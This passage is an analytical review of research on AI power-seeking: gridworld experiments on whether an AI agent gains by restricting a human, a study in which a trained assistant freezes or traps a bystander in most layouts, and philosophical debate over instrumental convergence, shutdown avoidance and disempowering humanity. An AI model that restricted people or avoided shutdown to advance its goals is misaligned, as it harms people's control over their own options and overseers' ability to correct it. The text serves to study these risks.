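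H is still better off with A in a corner, while A is better off in the centre. This conflict is the strongest argument for the paper's reading. It gives H a reason to limit A's options, but A has almost no reason to limit H's, much as pedestrians would prefer fewer cars even though drivers gain nothing by making them wait. H never acts on its reason because it finishes learning before A has any goals.

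In the maze's dead-end corridor, by contrast, A's POWER is highest in the states where it could trap H, so A does gain from being able to restrict H. This is the clearest case of rivalry in the published results.

### Where the correlation disappears

Suppose each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other. H's POWER would then be a function f of H's cell, and A's POWER a function g of A's cell. The 81 joint states pair every cell for H with every cell for A, so the average of f × g equals the average of f times the average of g. The covariance and α are therefore both zero. This holds on any grid, at any horizon, and however well A plans.

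The negative α on the 3x3 grid therefore comes entirely from the assumption that rewards depend on both agents' positions. Harris and Suo chose a strong version, in which every step A takes gives H a completely different set of rewards. People care about some of what AI systems do, but an AI doesn't change everything a person values each time it acts. If half of the variance in each agent's rewards came from its own cell and half from the joint state, the one-step reasoning would give an α of only about −0.16.

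The shape of the reward distribution matters too. Harris and Suo suggest testing alternatives to the uniform distribution, because real-world rewards are sparser and often follow power laws. For short-sighted agents, we can work out the sparse case by hand. Let each joint state be worth 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. If H can reach k cells and A can reach n, they can reach kn joint states, and rarely will more than one of these hold a reward. If H moves towards that reward, A lands on the right cell with probability 1/n. H's POWER is therefore about knp × 1/n = kp, whatever A's options are. A's POWER is about np. As rewards become rarer, α tends to zero.

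Nobody has published the equivalent results for far-sighted agents, which would need new simulations.

### How much does the human lose?

A correlation has no units, so an α of −0.5 could mean that H loses almost all of its POWER or almost none. In the one-step case, moving A from a corner to the centre of the 3x3 grid lowers H's POWER by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the 3x3 grid, α crossed zero at a β of 0.2. A developer who got β above that value would still have no assurance of safety, because β can fail to reflect disagreement about the few outcomes that matter most.

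A positive α does not rule out conflict. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends who play Minecraft, a building game, and benefit from each other's structures. Their POWERs might be positively correlated overall, but if one friend mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

A more direct measure would keep the joint state fixed and change only A's behaviour. We could compute H's POWER when A moves at random and subtract H's POWER when A pursues its own goals. The difference is how much POWER H loses because A has become capable. For very short-sighted agents with unrelated goals, this loss is zero in every joint state, even though α is −0.60. Harris and Suo did not report this comparison.

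### The evidence so far

Harris and Suo describe their findings as "existence proofs" and say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. They think that instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but add that they could be wrong, which would be good news. They would find it more interesting to identify settings where the effect doesn't occur, since those might contain hints about how to prevent it.

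Gladstone AI released POWERplay partly so that others could turn such questions into experiments. The package includes saved results for comparison. The company hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. Web searches for POWERplay by name turn up no independent replication and no outside study that uses it, though work that cites it less prominently may exist. Testing new seed policies and reward distributions would be more informative than re-running the code, which would check the numbers but not the interpretation.

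### A trained assistant and a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, did compare a capable AI with one that moves at random. They placed three agents on a 5x5 grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander whose interests are not part of the assistant's training. The user and the bystander each head for a goal cell, earn a reward of 1 on arrival and get a new goal. Boxes and walls block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

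Yang and colleagues measure empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. Formally, it is the mutual information between the agent's actions and its state some steps later. An agent that chooses with equal odds among four actions has two bits of empowerment if each action leads to a different place, and zero if they all lead to the same place.

Unlike POWER, empowerment involves no rewards. An AI that shared a person's goals and fulfilled them without waiting for instructions could give that person high POWER but very little empowerment.

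The horizon in these experiments is three steps. The estimate varies an agent's first action, after which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. It therefore reflects the situations the trained assistant has created, such as a blocked passage, but not what the assistant would do next.

The bystander counts as disempowered if its empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with a random one. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of capability, and trained assistants with two different objectives. One objective was to maximise the user's empowerment. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered:

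| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the most striking result. An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves randomly when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to stop the bystander from moving.

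Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. When assistants that maximised the user's empowerment gained the ability to move any box, the share of layouts with a disempowered bystander fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left the bystander trapped.

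The lower percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, so an assistant equally likely to raise or lower it would score about 50%. Where the score was 27%, the bystander was usually no worse off than with a random assistant. The layouts are also unusual, because the generator starts the user where boxes can trap it and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often the bystander would lose empowerment on grids in general.

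Still, the study adds a result that the Gladstone experiments lack. With the layouts held fixed, changing the assistant's objective moved the rate from 27% to 96%. The environment gives an AI opportunities to restrict people, but the AI's objective strongly affects whether it uses them. However, like Agent H, the user and the bystander cannot learn to respond to the AI's actions.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using a separate set of 110 layouts where an agent had to collect a key before its goal counted. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, while the user's fell. The method requires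 someone to choose how much weight each person gets, which the experiment set equally, and it requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do.

### From instrumental value to behaviour

An AI would not necessarily restrict people, even where doing so would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things such as power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

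Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. POWER measures Goal Realization, or how useful a state is for an agent's goals. Agent A pursues whatever is useful to it only because it maximises a single reward function that gives no weight to H's interests. An AI with some concern for people could have the same opportunity at the mouth of the corridor and not take it.

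Thorstad also objects to arguments based on what most reward functions favour, such as the theorems of Turner and colleagues, because training doesn't set an agent's values at random. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady just because there may be many more ways to harm her than to help her cross the street. The same objection applies to β = 0, which describes an AI whose makers have completely failed to give it human goals.

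Thorstad supports his optimism with a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The conversation shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do in the middle of a long task.

Thorstad also objects to how options are counted. Turner's theorems imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, and we can learn little about its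 behaviour by counting them.

The gridworlds have the same weakness. If we divided one cell into several copies, each with its own random reward, the POWER of the neighbouring cells would rise although nothing important had changed. A defender of the theorems could answer that options in the outside world, unlike those in Dreamland, differ in ways that matter to many goals. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals an AI might have, and we can't establish it by counting states.

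Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenged the link between the theorems and catastrophic risk. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney responded to such criticism with a partial defence of instrumental convergence. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps every distribution available and adds new ones.

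Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no general ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first option, while an agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on which kind of agent we expect. POWER can rank every state on a grid only because Harris and Suo fixed a distribution of rewards in advance.

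Tarsney thinks the argument is strong again if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to agents with almost any goal. He thinks we may learn little from it in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power uses up resources and is risky. In reply to the objection that an AI might dislike seeking power, he argues that if we know nothing about its values, it is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. Thorstad's best reply is that developers do know something about those values, because they chose the training. Tarsney himself says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random.

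Tarsney uses the example of friends ordering a pizza to show when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If each friend would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one could have the power to get their way only if the others lacked the power to stop them. Tarsney calls for formal work on when agents have reason to disempower others. The Gladstone experiments are an early attempt to answer that question, but the human in them can neither defer to the AI nor refuse it.

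Turner has become more cautious about his results. In the 2021 version of their paper, he and his colleagues already warned that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems to agents that are far from optimal. The newer theorems depend on whether an agent is "retargetable", meaning that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, would redirect it towards different outcomes. Turner considers this version more applicable to trained systems. He now thinks that studying optimal policies is a misleading approach to alignment, and that the original paper wrongly treated reward as a trained agent's goal. By September 2024 he no longer felt pessimistic about the technical side of aligning advanced AI.
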